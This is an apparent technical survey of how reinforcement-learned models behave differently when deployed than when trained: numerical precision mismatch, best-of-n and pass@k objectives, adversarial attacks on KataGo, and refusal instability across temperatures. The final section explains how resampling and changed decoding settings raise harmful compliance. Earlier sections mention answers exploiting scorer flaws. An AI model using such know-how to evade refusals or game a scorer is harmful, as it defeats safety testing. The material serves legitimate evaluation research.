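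Expert-routing replay removes this source of mismatch. As *FP8-RL* (2026) explains, the inference engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training engine uses the same ones in the update. The training system in *Avalon-M1* (2026) combines replay with a single shared copy of the weights and 32-bit precision for the final scores. A small numerical gap remains because the two engines still use different kernels.

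### Biased updates and the wrong objective

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave an early account of the problem. They found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. They write the update that such systems perform as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big],$$

where θ stands for the weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The formula would give the gradient of J(π) if the answers came from π. They come from μ, so the update is biased.

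Their remedy, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by the importance ratio, capped at a constant C:

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\;C\right).$$

Tokens that μ produces more often than π get less weight, and tokens that μ produces less often get more. The cap C, often 2 or 3, reintroduces some bias but prevents a few tokens from dominating the update. Yu and colleagues show that some cap is necessary. In a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, their bound on the squared error of the update was more than twenty times as high with exact, uncapped ratios as with no correction.

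Yu and colleagues criticise a fixed cap because the ratio depends on the model's confidence as well as on the engines' disagreement. If p is the training engine's probability and ε is the difference between the engines in log-odds, the ratio is p + (1 − p)e^ε. With ε = 1, it is 1.02 for p = 0.99 and 2.5 for p = 0.1, so a cap of 2 affects only the token with p = 0.1. They propose a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), which takes effect at the same ε for every p. It gave the highest average accuracy of the corrections they tested on three mixture-of-experts models.

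Reweighting can at best make the update equal to the gradient of J(π), the objective for the training engine's policy, but users receive answers from μ. Even a perfectly corrected update can therefore improve the training policy while making the deployed one worse.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* indicates how often updates go wrong. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and recalculated token probabilities after each of the first ten updates. For 17.3% of tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to the one indicated by the advantage. This never happened when the inference engine matched the training engine exactly.

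The training log records the reward of μ, because the inference engine generated the answers. A developer can therefore see when μ gets worse. But the logged reward applies to the deployed policy only if users get their answers from the same engine at the same precision.

### FP16 against BF16

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the root cause is BF16, the number format that most developers use for training. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has 8 for the exponent, which sets the range, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the precision, while FP16 has 5 and 10. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. FP16's narrower range can turn very small gradients into zero, so training programs multiply the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor.

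With the weights held fixed, FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. Qi and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 mathematics problems that it already solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound algorithm should approach 100%. The table gives the highest training accuracy. Where it shows two figures, they come from different training programs.

| Format and algorithm | Highest accuracy (%) | Later training |
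|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO | 73, 84 | Collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with truncated ratios per token | 82, 88 | Collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with one ratio per answer, dropping answers above the cap | 95 | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99 | Stable |

On AIME 2024, the best BF16 method scored 34% and FP16 scored 39%. FP16 also made training more stable in larger models, including a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. In another test, keeping the training engine in BF16 and switching the inference engine to 32-bit numbers also prevented the collapse, but generation took nearly three times as long.

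Comparing the training runs does not measure the deployment gap, because the runs produced different weights. Qi and colleagues read the lower scores of the stable BF16 run as evidence of the gap, but they also say that using one ratio per answer slows learning, which could also lower scores. They come closest to measuring the gap when they compare the original model at three precisions, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens.

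| Precision | AMC 2023 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 62.4 | 29.9 |
| FP16 | 63.1 | 30.9 |
| FP32 | 62.4 | 28.4 |

With 32 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, chance alone gives each AIME score a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, so the table shows no clear gap. But the test used the model before reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether that training adapts the weights to one engine's rounding errors.

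### Testing each update on the inference engine

Liang and colleagues propose a different goal, monotonic inference policy improvement, which means that every update should improve the policy users receive. They start from the training policy's improvement plus the change in the deployment gap, and write that change as two terms, which gives three in all for update k:

$$J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)=\big[J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\pi_{k+1})\big]+\big[J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\big]+\big[J(\pi_k)-J(\mu_k)\big].$$

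The last two terms add up to J(π_{k+1}) − J(μ_k), the difference in performance between the new training policy and the policy that generated the answers. The MIPU method first tries to increase this sum with a GRPO update that uses truncated importance sampling.

It then checks the first term, the gap after the update. The program copies the new weights to the inference engine, generates several answers to each of a set of validation prompts and calculates

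$$\hat T=-\,\text{mean}(\rho_i A_i),$$

where A_i is the advantage of answer i and ρ_i is the geometric mean of its token ratios π/μ. If this estimate falls below a tolerance −c, the program restores the previous weights and the optimiser's state.

Suppose two correct answers have an advantage of +1 and two wrong ones have an advantage of −1. If ρ is 1.02 for the correct answers and 0.99 for the wrong ones, the estimate is −0.015. The training engine gives the correct answers a higher probability than the inference engine does, and the wrong ones a lower probability, which suggests that part of the improvement has not carried over to the inference engine.

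Liang and colleagues tested MIPU with FP8 rollouts, where the inference engine uses 8-bit numbers. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.86 | 64.42 |
| GRPO, masking large ratios | 51.73 | 63.42 |
| GRPO, lowering the learning rate over time | 52.23 | 65.66 |
| MIPU | 53.97 | 66.71 |

MIPU was also the only method whose accuracy didn't drop sharply later in training. On the 4B model, its corrected update alone scored 65.36. The rollback test alone prevented a collapse but scored 62.81, less than plain GRPO, because it could only reject poor updates, not improve them. A run that rejected 67.0% of its updates at random still collapsed, while a run that used the test rejected 53.5% and stayed stable.

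The method doesn't guarantee monotonic improvement. The estimate measures the gap after an update, so the new policy can pass the test and still be worse than the previous one. Liang and colleagues tested only these two fairly small models and did not compare MIPU with FP16 or other software changes.

### Precision, step size or drift

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that the number format is the root cause. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, its accuracy collapsed after about 300 updates, just as the mismatch surged. At 10⁻⁷, with the same software, the mismatch stayed low. At the higher rate, training collapsed in much the same way with FP16 as with BF16.

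In their analysis, progress is proportional to the learning rate and the damage from noisy updates is proportional to its square, so halving the rate halves progress but cuts the damage to a quarter. Their bound on the gradient error grows with the square of answer length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. In their runs, average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around update 100, well before the collapse. They treat this jump as a warning. Their program waits until the total number of updates is about 1.8 times the number at the jump, then halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. This stabilised training in both formats.

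Marek and Ryabinin attribute the collapse to drift, the pull toward the sampler that also arises under truncation. They say drift leads to collapse because the sampler moves with the model. Suppose the model is a single number, now 0, and rounding always puts the sampler 0.1 above it. An update moves the model a tenth of the way toward the sampler, to 0.01, and the program then copies the new weights to the sampler, which moves to 0.11. After 100 updates the model is at 1, ten times the original error. If the sampler had stayed at 0.1, the model would have approached 0.1 and gone no further.

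To test this, they added a random offset to the sampler's weights and kept it fixed throughout training. Training still collapsed, and larger offsets made it collapse earlier. With three increasingly large offsets, one method failed at roughly updates 160, 80 and 20. The effects of a weight mismatch can therefore build up even when the mismatch stays constant. This could also explain why some teams find FP8 rollouts stable while Microsoft AI saw runs diverge with 16-bit ones, since a mild mismatch may take many more updates to destabilise training.

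Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate rounding from a second cause, stale weights. Many systems keep generating answers with old weights while the training engine moves on. The mismatch for each token then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

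Over 40 updates, an FP8 sampler's numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token, or roughly 2% of the token's probability, while the policy lag of a sampler that kept its initial weights grew about a hundredfold. The table gives Qwen3-0.6B's final percentage accuracy on a number puzzle. The model scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training without either kind of mismatch.

| Correction | FP8 sampler | Stale sampler |
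|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Zhang and colleagues saw the discrepancy surge, which stale weights cannot explain because the team made only one update per batch. Li and colleagues may have found it steady because they deliberately kept their runs short enough to avoid a collapse. In a longer run, Zhu and colleagues measured the part of the mismatch that has the same sign on every token and therefore adds up over an answer. This part was 7–10% of the average mismatch during normal training and 51% when the collapse began. The mismatch may stay steady until drift has moved the weights far enough, and then grow quickly.

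*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* provides the clearest evidence on what causes training to collapse, because it changes only the mismatch. It uses VeXact, an inference engine that reproduces the training engine's probabilities bit for bit. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the run with ordinary vLLM began to decline after update 280, and its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with VeXact reached 0.534 at the same learning rate, so the learning rate alone did not cause the collapse.

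These explanations are largely compatible. Precision affects the size of the error in each update, and the learning rate affects how fast the errors accumulate, so a developer can prevent a collapse by reducing either the error or the learning rate. The FP16 results still conflict, because FP16 prevented a collapse for Qi and colleagues but not for Zhang and colleagues. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' FP16 training on matched engines would show whether the remaining mismatch caused the collapse.

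### Accuracy lost without a collapse

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *QaRL* that generating answers takes about 70% of training time, which gives developers a strong reason to use low-precision rollouts. *QaRL* compares three ways of training the same 30-billion-parameter model by average accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Inference engine | Training engine | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
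| BF16 | BF16 | 52.1 |
| Low precision | BF16 | 45.7 |
| Low precision | Low precision for probabilities | 51.2 |

In the last row, their method keeps a BF16 copy of the weights but quantises it before computing probabilities, so that the training engine closely imitates the inference engine. The gradients are still computed in higher precision. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy and made training 1.3 times as fast as with BF16 throughout. It also brings the objective closer to the low-precision model that a developer may want to deploy. Gu and colleagues add a stricter limit on updates from wrong answers, because long low-precision answers tend to contain repetitive, garbled text.

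The harm to training depends on how severe the quantisation is. Marek and Ryabinin trained the same family of model with an FP8 sampler for 800 updates without correction, and the run did about as well as the corrected ones. When they also reduced the sampler's memory of earlier tokens to 4 bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 updates. Runs corrected with truncated importance sampling or score centering still reached training accuracies of 51% and 52% respectively, compared with 58% for the uncorrected FP8 run.

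Even when mismatched training doesn't collapse, it can therefore lower scores by several percentage points or not at all. However, these comparisons are between different sets of weights, so they measure the effect of training with a mismatch, not the deployment gap. The only comparison here of the same weights at different precisions is Qi and colleagues' test of the original model, which found no clear difference. A direct test of the deployment gap would run one set of finished weights on both engines, with the same prompts and sampling settings.

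### Matching the engines bit for bit

If both engines give exactly the same probabilities for the same weights, the update has no bias from the mismatch, and the deployment gap between them is zero. Until recently, matching them exactly was too slow for most training. Zhu and colleagues report that forcing both engines to add numbers in the same order can reduce training throughput by up to 91%.

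Their system, Unimatch, avoids most of this slowdown by making the order of addition irrelevant. Where possible, each processor computes complete results, so the engine only has to collect them. Elsewhere, the engine converts partial sums to integers before adding them, because integer addition gives the same total in any order. Training steps took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified engines.

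Zhu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model for 300 steps. With unmodified engines, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 34.3% to 2.2%, and adding truncated importance sampling did not prevent a collapse. With Unimatch, accuracy kept improving. Corrections can work well in other settings, such as a VeXact experiment on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. There, a run that truncated the ratios and rejected answers with too large a total mismatch closely tracked the exactly matched run. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes such corrections as only a partial remedy, because the two engines still compute different probabilities.

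Exact matching does not remove the lag from stale weights, and a developer can still deploy the model at a different temperature or with truncation. The match also covers only the engines used in training. Zhu and colleagues found that changing a single setting of an ordinary engine can cause a large mismatch. So a provider who later serves the model on other software, or at lower numerical precision, creates a new difference between the trained policy and the deployed one. Safety test results from the matched engine would then need checking on the engine that serves users, since quantisation can also affect refusals.

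## Models trained on single answers and deployed with selection or search

Even when both engines compute identical probabilities, the deployed policy differs from the trained one if the system generates several answers and returns only one. GRPO and similar algorithms normally credit each answer for its own reward. A developer can deploy the model with best-of-n, which draws n answers and returns the one a scorer ranks highest, or with a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer. Game programs often use tree search, which explores many continuations, rates the resulting positions and picks the move that leads to the best ones. The weights stay the same, but the policy with the highest reward on single answers may not be the best one to deploy.

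### Two policies that change places

Suppose policy X always solves half of the problems in a set and never solves the rest, while policy Y solves each problem with probability 0.3. The table shows the share of problems each policy solves under four kinds of deployment, with voting ties broken at random.

| Deployment | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Eight answers and a perfect checker | 0.50 | 0.94 |
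| Majority vote of eight, wrong answers all different | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Majority vote of eight, wrong answers all the same | 0.50 | 0.13 |

With a perfect checker, Y fails only if all eight answers are wrong, which has a probability of 0.7 to the power of 8, or about 0.06. Even with two answers, Y is more likely than X to succeed, at 0.51 to 0.50. Training on single answers would still favour X. Y has a lower pass@1 than X but a higher pass@8, where pass@k is the probability of solving a problem at least once in k attempts.

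Voting needs no checker, but its success depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that, as the number of answers grows, the accuracy of a majority vote converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution. For Y, the limit is 1 if every wrong answer is less common than the right one, and 0 if any wrong answer is more common.

### The best-of-n distribution

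Best-of-n is itself a policy, and its probabilities follow from those of the original policy π. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive them for a scorer that never gives two answers the same score:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n .$$

F(y) is the probability that a single draw from π scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the probability that none of the n answers scores higher than y. The second removes the cases where all n answers score lower than y, since y cannot be among them.

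They also prove a limit on how far selection moves the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\Vert\,\pi)\le \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Each answer can be given a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. The percentile of a single draw is uniform, while the highest of n percentiles has density nu^(n−1). The KL divergence of the second distribution from the first is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u under the second. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If an answer is common enough to cover a range of percentiles, merging that range into one answer cannot increase the divergence.

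The limit is 1.2 for n = 8 and 3.6 for n = 100. Earlier papers often treated this limit as the exact divergence, which is roughly right when every answer is very improbable. Beirami and colleagues give a fair coin as a counterexample. If heads scores higher than tails, best-of-n returns heads with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, although the formula grows without bound as n increases.

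A safety test on single answers puts an upper limit on the rate of harm under best-of-n, because best-of-n can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the n draws is harmful. If single answers are harmful with probability q, the deployed rate is at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is less than nq. With n = 8, a rate of 1 in 10,000 can therefore rise to about 8 in 10,000 if the scorer scores harmful answers highest. An attacker who resubmits a prompt until the model complies gets the same increase. If the scorer ranks every harmless answer above every harmful one, the rate falls to qⁿ, which is practically zero for rare harms.

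### Selection by a scorer that makes mistakes

A scorer can score nearly all answers correctly and still make best-of-n results worse when n is large. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and get a score of 1, while 69% are wrong and get 0. The remaining 1% are also wrong but exploit a flaw in the scorer and get 2. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if none of the n draws exploits the flaw and at least one is correct, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ.

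| n | Correct answers returned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.63 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

Accuracy peaks at n = 10 and then falls sharply, while the average score keeps rising. A developer who chose n by the average score would therefore pick the largest value available. A test at n = 10 would also not reveal the lower accuracy at n = 500.

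Combining the scores with a vote avoids the collapse in this example. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of all answers that agree and returns the answer with the highest total. With many draws, the correct answer collects about 0.30 points per draw and the flawed ones at most 0.02, so the correct answer wins. *Inference Scaling Laws* finds that weighted voting has a higher limit than plain voting as long as the scorer rates correct solutions higher on average. A higher average is not enough for best-of-n, because a single overrated answer can make it return the wrong one.

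### Early attempts to train for the deployed procedure

Instead of accepting the mismatch, a developer can build the deployment procedure into training. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) did this for models that describe pictures and use greedy decoding after training. The algorithm samples a caption y, generates the greedy caption ŷ as well, and updates the weights in the direction

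$$\big(R(y)-R(\hat y)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

A sampled caption becomes more probable only if it scores higher than the greedy caption, which is the one users would have received. The paper argues that this forces the model to improve under the decoding used at test time. But the greedy reward is only a baseline, and under exact sampling, subtracting it does not change the average update, just as adding any constant to the advantages would not. The objective is still the expected reward of the sampled captions, so in the corridor with a reversed cell, this method would still learn a policy that fails when run greedily. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, got better results with a different baseline and no extra computation, which suggests that the greedy baseline was not essential.

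Methods from 2024 changed the training objective. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained models for their performance under best-of-n. The models learned to mix their best answers with more varied ones that might suit a particular prompt better. A second method, InfAlign, trains for a high win rate after best-of-n selection. According to Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, this objective is equivalent under certain conditions to ordinary training with a KL penalty and a transformed reward. In those cases, developers can keep their usual algorithm and change only the reward.

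### The pass@k objective

If a model solves a problem with probability p, and training should maximise pass@k, the objective and its gradient for that problem are

$$1-(1-p)^k\qquad\text{and}\qquad k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p .$$

Ordinary training follows ∇p with a weight of 1, so the pass@k objective changes only how much each problem counts. For k = 8, problems with a success rate below about 0.26 count for more than in ordinary training, and the others count for less. The reason, according to *RSPO* (2025), is that a model that solves a problem half the time has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row, so making it more reliable on that problem adds almost nothing to pass@10.

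Tang and colleagues estimate this gradient by giving each answer an advantage equal to the best reward in its group minus the best reward among the other answers. When rewards are 0 or 1, an answer gets credit only if it is the only correct one in its group. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, and it requires groups of exactly k answers.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) removed that restriction by averaging over all subsets of size k in a group of n answers. A correct answer receives a reward of k/n. A wrong one receives k/n times the chance that a random subset containing it also contains a correct answer. With n = 16, k = 8 and one correct answer, the correct answer gets 0.50 and each wrong one gets 0.23. With eight correct answers, both kinds get almost exactly 0.50, so the model learns practically nothing from the group.

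The table compares models trained for average reward with models trained for pass@8. Scores are percentages of problems solved. The first row comes from Tang and colleagues and the others from Walder and Karkhanis.

| Model and test | Attempts | One try, average reward | One try, pass@8 | Several tries, average reward | Several tries, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, programming contests | 10 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
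| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 8 | 22.2 | 20.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, programming | 8 | 37.7 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 65.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1, easy subset) | 16 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |

In the first three rows, training for several tries improved results with several tries but made single answers worse. The advantage grew with the number of tries. With 100 tries, the Llama model trained for pass@8 solved 51.8% of the contest problems, compared with 39.8% for the model trained for single answers. Deploying the pass@8 model to give one answer would lose 5.6 points.

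Ordinary training stalled because the puzzles were so hard that the model rarely found anything to reinforce. Training for pass@8 helped it find solutions and improved its single answers. Walder and Karkhanis also trained a model for pass@8 for 1,500 updates and then switched to training it for single answers. It matched ordinary training on pass@1 and did better with several tries.

Tang and colleagues found a smaller loss on single answers with a variant that subtracts the group's mean advantage. With PPO, this variant scored 2.3 points lower on single answers to the contest problems and 10.5 points higher with ten tries. The subtraction could also matter because the original advantages are never negative. By the sign law of Wang, Steeves and Liu, uncorrected truncation would then reduce the variety that pass@k depends on. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates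 for Max@K Policy Gradients*, propose an estimator whose advantages average zero, to make training more stable.

### Why single answers get worse

On any one problem, pass@1 and pass@k rise and fall together because both depend only on p, the probability that a single sample is correct. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflict between the two metrics to the model weights shared across problems. An update that helps with one problem may hurt another, and pass@k training gives hard problems the most influence.

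Suppose 80% of problems are easy, with a success rate of 0.90, and 20% are hard, with a rate of 0.10. An update raises the rate on hard problems to 0.15 and lowers it on easy ones to 0.88. Pass@1 falls from 0.740 to 0.734, but pass@8 rises from 0.914 to 0.946, because within eight tries the model still solves almost every easy problem and now solves more of the hard ones.

Barakat and colleagues observed the same pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for pass@8. Over 500 updates and five runs, pass@8 rose by 1.65 points on average and pass@1 fell by 2.40. The cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients fell from 0.03 at the start to −0.25 by the end, so a step that improved pass@8 tended to make single answers worse.

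This drawback is avoidable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines the objectives for every k up to a limit T, weighting each by 1/k. The method, MaxRL, needs only a small code change, which divides each advantage by the group's mean reward. The table shows how much a problem counts under each objective.

| Success rate | Average reward | Pass@8 | MaxRL, T = 16 |
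|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 1.1 |

Pass@8 gives the hardest of these problems about seven million times the weight of the easiest, while MaxRL gives it only about ten times the weight and so still helps preserve success on easy problems. On four mathematics tests with two Qwen3 models, MaxRL's single answers were at least as good as GRPO's. Its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight comparisons. With a perfect checker, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many answers as MaxRL to achieve the same result.

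### Several policies instead of several draws

Repeated draws from one policy waste some attempts. If a policy uses five methods with equal probability, five answers cover all five methods only 3.84% of the time. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, instead trained five policies together and drew one answer from each. The policies shared one language model and differed only in a small set of added weights, except on the arithmetic task, which used five small networks. The table compares them with a single policy, also trained for pass@5. The "one try" figure for the five policies is their average.

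| Task | One try, single policy | One try, five policies | Five tries, single policy | Five tries, one per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 93.4 | 32.5 | 95.5 | 99.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 56.8 | 39.8 | 90.6 | 93.2 |
| Small sudokus | 40.9 | 34.6 | 74.2 | 80.3 |
| Word problems | 52.1 | 56.6 | 85.5 | 90.4 |

The result was most extreme in arithmetic, where each policy had specialised so much that one answer from a randomly chosen policy would be correct only a third of the time. Even with five tries, deployment has to match training closely. On all four tasks, choosing a policy at random for each try did worse than using each policy once, and on three it also did worse than the single policy. Five answers from any one of the sudoku policies solved at most 48.1% of the puzzles.

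### Go programs with more search

KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its network gives a probability for each move and estimates who will win. A tree search uses both to choose moves during self-play, and the network then learns to imitate the search's choices and predict the winner. Self-play adds some exploration noise and limits the search to keep games fast. Users can run the finished program without the noise and with far more search. The amount of search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

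More search makes KataGo much stronger against ordinary opponents. Without search it plays about as well as a top European player, and at 4,096 visits it is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether search also protects KataGo from an opponent trained specifically to beat it. This opponent could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and it loses to human amateurs.

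The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Its search uses the same network to rate positions, so it can choose losing moves that the network rates highly, as best-of-n can with a flawed scorer. The table gives the attackers' results against KataGo at different search budgets, including results against later networks whose training included such positions.

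| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | Ring attack | No search | 100 |
| Original (2022) | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3 |
| Original (2022) | Ring attack | 1,000,000 | 82 |
| Original (2022) | Ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72 |
| Retrained (May 2023) | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47 |
| Retrained (May 2023) | Ring attack, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5 |
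| Retrained (December 2023) | New attack | 512 | 91 |

More search helped the original network, but very slowly. KataGo still lost most games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The figures for one and ten million visits come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

Results from an earlier attacker show how a test at one search budget can mislead. The attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, but rose to 88% when the attacker took KataGo's search into account in planning its own moves. The drop to 15% therefore did not show that a little search solves the problem. As in Littman's soccer game, the test has to include an opponent that adapts to the deployed version.

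KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the retrained network at one search setting. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won almost half of its games against the retrained network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, so search protected the retrained network better than it had protected the original.

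The developers continued the training and increased the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a new attack on the December 2023 network, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones for no benefit. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but weakened more at high search budgets than the ring attacks did. Human experts can also carry out the later attacks. The retraining had fixed the positions the developers knew about, and a test with the old attacker would have missed the remaining weakness.

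## Refusal tests repeated under other temperatures and precisions

Safety testers commonly send a model harmful requests and report the share it refuses. A chatbot can pass such a test and later give harmful answers because its provider may run the same weights at a different temperature or precision. The share it refuses may change with these settings, depending on how likely the model is to refuse each request, which a single answer does not show.

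### What temperature does to a single refusal

Suppose the first token of a reply determines whether the model refuses, and the odds of refusing are 9 to 1 at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T, so at T = 0.5 they are 81 to 1.

| Temperature | Complies on one try (%) | Complies at least once in ten tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 12 |
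| 0.7 | 4.2 | 35 |
| 1 | 10 | 65 |
| 1.5 | 19 | 88 |
| 2 | 25 | 94 |

If a model deployed at temperature 1 refuses a request nine times in ten and complies otherwise, a greedy test would always record a refusal. If the model complied nine times in ten instead, the greedy test would always record compliance, and a higher temperature would make the model refuse more often.

Rare failures are easy to miss even when a test uses the right temperature. If a model complies once in 1,000 draws on average, a test with 1,000 draws has a 63% chance of including at least one failure, while a test with 20 draws has only a 2% chance.

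*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier research finding that the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses. The calculation is therefore a reasonable first approximation, although a real model can change course later in its reply. Earlier work also showed that attackers can weaken a model's refusals just by changing its decoding settings.

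### Prompts that flip while the average holds

A refusal flip is a prompt that the same model refuses under one sampling setting or random seed and answers under another. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) looked for flips in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed between seeds at a fixed temperature.

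| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 |

The average rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that answers at this temperature may be less coherent, in which case the low rate would not mean that the models were safer.

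Some of the flips are between a refusal and a partly compliant answer. With three labels (refusal, partial compliance and compliance), an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped across the four models. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The judge also adds some noise. For 154 prompts, Qwen2.5 7B gave the same greedy answer all five times, but the judge labelled the answers to nine of them inconsistently.

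An older test seems to contradict these results. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 on 440 unsafe instructions. The table gives the share that each model fulfilled.

| Model | T = 0.7 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.65 |
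| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Xie and colleagues concluded that greedy decoding made no significant difference. They also ran the test three times at temperature 0.7 on 26 open models, and the overall rates varied little.

Both results can be true, because the average can stay the same while responses to individual prompts change. Suppose a model always refuses 70 of 100 prompts and always answers 14. At temperature 0.7, it answers each of 8 of the remaining 16 with probability 30% and each of the other 8 with probability 70%, so it answers 22 prompts on average. Under greedy decoding, it refuses the first 8 and answers the other 8, so it again answers 22. Yet over five runs at temperature 0.7, it would give both a refusal and an answer on about 13 of the 16 borderline prompts.

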